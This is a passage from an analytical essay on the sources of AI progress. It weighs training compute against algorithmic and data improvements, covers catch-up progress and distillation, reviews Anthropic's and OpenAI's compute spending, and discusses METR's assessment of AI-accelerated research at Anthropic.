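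| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold figures are statistically compatible with no progress. Compute has a much weaker effect in the bottom row, which is closest to the frontier. At that slope, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or about 70%. Even in the full sample, all of the shared progress came before the middle of 2024, with none in the following nine months, so a steady yearly rate would be misleading.

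Training compute was probably the largest source of improvement in the best non-reasoning models, but this may not be true of reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, including o1, to their analysis, they found that frontier progress depended less on training compute.

Compute efficiency also varied widely between developers. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. But Microsoft's Phi 4 also accounted for many of the suspiciously low prices in Epoch AI's 2025 study, and training data that resembles a benchmark would make a model look more efficient in both analyses.

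### Catching up with an older model

Researchers use the term "catch-up progress" for the fall in the training compute needed to match an existing model. The smallest model that passed 15% needed 50 times less compute than the first model to do so. Including small developers raises the reduction to almost 8,000-fold.

In late 2025, an analyst combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' index to measure catch-up progress, or how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of 13 capability levels, the analyst fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average and 16-fold at the median level, compared with roughly threefold in the older pre-training estimates.

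The fall in compute ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the capability level. The largest fall started with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but a week is too short to discover a tenfold improvement. Picking the lowest compute estimate at each level also favours estimates that are too low. An early version of the analysis gave a 200-fold fall because the figures for a couple of models were wrong.

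A critic argued that the result was mostly due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used more compute to make up for weaker methods. When the analyst removed both models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but also objected that later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to reason at length. The analysis used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so a model that took little compute to train but wrote very long answers would count as efficient.

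In one of the analyst's own checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost about as much per token and used many more tokens, so some of the cost saved in training shifted to customers, who paid more to run it.

The two sides ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. The analyst predicted 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200 for catch-up progress generally.

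The training compute a model needs can fall by this much while prices fall more slowly. Under Chinchilla scaling, developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. A model that needs 60 times less training compute would then have about eight times fewer weights, and each token would cost roughly an eighth as much to generate. A 16-fold fall in compute would make tokens four times cheaper. The MIT group's five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices is in a similar range. This is only a rough guide, since developers often train small models on more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends.

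Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier for several reasons. As with prices, the first model to reach a level of capability is often larger than it needs to be. Competitors learn from its release that the level is possible, and sometimes how to reach it. Most importantly, developers can distil a strong model into a weaker one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model of one year takes 10^26 operations to train. Methods then improve threefold, so training an equally capable model from scratch a year later takes 3.3 × 10^25. The developer has also trained a better model with 4 × 10^26 operations and used its answers to teach a small model, which matches the original model after only 5 × 10^24 operations of training. Catch-up progress is therefore 20-fold, although methods improved only threefold. The remaining factor of nearly seven depends on the larger model having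 been trained first.

### Better data and stronger teachers

It isn't clear whether that factor of seven should count as algorithmic. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the Mertens study that passed 15%, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs. The study lists its training compute as 10^21.4 operations, enough to train four billion weights on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure appears to cover just the retraining. If it included the compute for the larger model, much or all of the 50-fold saving could disappear.

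The 60-fold estimate deliberately includes small models trained with help from better ones, on the grounds that existing models will normally help to train future ones. That makes sense for predicting when a capability will become cheap enough to spread, but the estimate is a poor guide to what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, because small models would soon run out of better models to learn from.

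Data raises a similar problem, because the method of Ho and colleagues can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Both lower the amount of text a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study in which a newly filtered dataset reportedly made training ten times as efficient, though most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They also cite Patel and Han, who argued in September 2026 that pre-training progress now comes mostly from data.

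A better filter for web pages is an improvement in method, because it costs little to reuse once written. Paying specialists to write thousands of worked solutions, or running a large model for weeks to generate practice problems, is closer to buying compute. The operation count of the final training run includes neither expense, so the usual calculation attributes the benefit to algorithms.

### Whether training has stopped growing

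Ord argued that the returns from larger pre-training runs had weakened by late 2024, but total spending on compute has kept growing. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. The company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

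Spending has probably grown faster than the compute it buys. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $9.9 billion in third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, the same capacity would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-term rates. Anthropic is now making much longer commitments. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about half of that due before the end of 2030.

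These totals also cover serving customers, reinforcement learning and experiments, so they don't show how much went into pre-training. Ord expected developers to spend more on inference, so a rising total is consistent with both his account and the opposite one. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates R&D compute from other compute for only three companies, and its figures for Anthropic come from press reports.

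One outside guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, is that training Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations, roughly what the long-term trend would predict. If so, the largest runs have kept growing. There is some support for Ord's claim that returns are weakening. In the Mertens data, a tenfold increase in compute raised the scores of large models by less than half as much as those of small ones, on the log-odds scale. But the compute figures for large models are often guesses, and errors in them would also make the effect of compute look weaker.

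Chips limit how long this growth can last. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year must keep taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests there is room for this now. But at these rates, a developer that started with 5% of the world's capacity would need all of it within about seven years.

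### Why the two causes are hard to separate

More compute also helps researchers find better algorithms. They have to test ideas by training models, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests can miss the best ideas. An improvement that depends on scale may look modest, or even harmful, until researchers test it in a large run.

Better algorithms can also lead to larger training budgets by raising revenue, and those budgets can lead to further algorithmic improvements. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) describe a loop in which better models earn more money, which pays for more compute, which is used to make better models. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, though Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms more generously than OpenAI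 does.

AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how this affects progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

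Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

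*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Compute could still be adding as much as before. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, six from steadily growing compute and four from better methods. At the headline figure of 1.9 times the old rate, they would now gain 19. If compute still adds six, everything else adds 13, which is more than three times as much as before and so a larger acceleration than the headline figure.

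If Anthropic's version of the index doesn't factor in cost, as Epoch AI's doesn't, some of the 13-point gain may come from longer answers rather than better methods.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence might not settle the question.

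Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because it gives AI the credit for work that also needed more experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress is 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress is twice as fast. The extra labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and AI's share is smaller if new employees supplied some of that labour. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, pointing out that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand labour and compute together because more ideas are little use without the chips to test them.

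METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't resolve this, because experiments use separate compute from the final training run. But Tadepalli's figure also depends on how one assigns credit for the effect of the extra chips. If Anthropic bought them because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, one could reasonably credit AI with part of that effect.

The split between training compute and algorithms matters for whether research could keep accelerating without more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same R&D compute would make software progress only 3.5 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as training compute allows. In that case, even if automated researchers made a breakthrough overnight, their company would have to wait for more chips before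 its models improved much.
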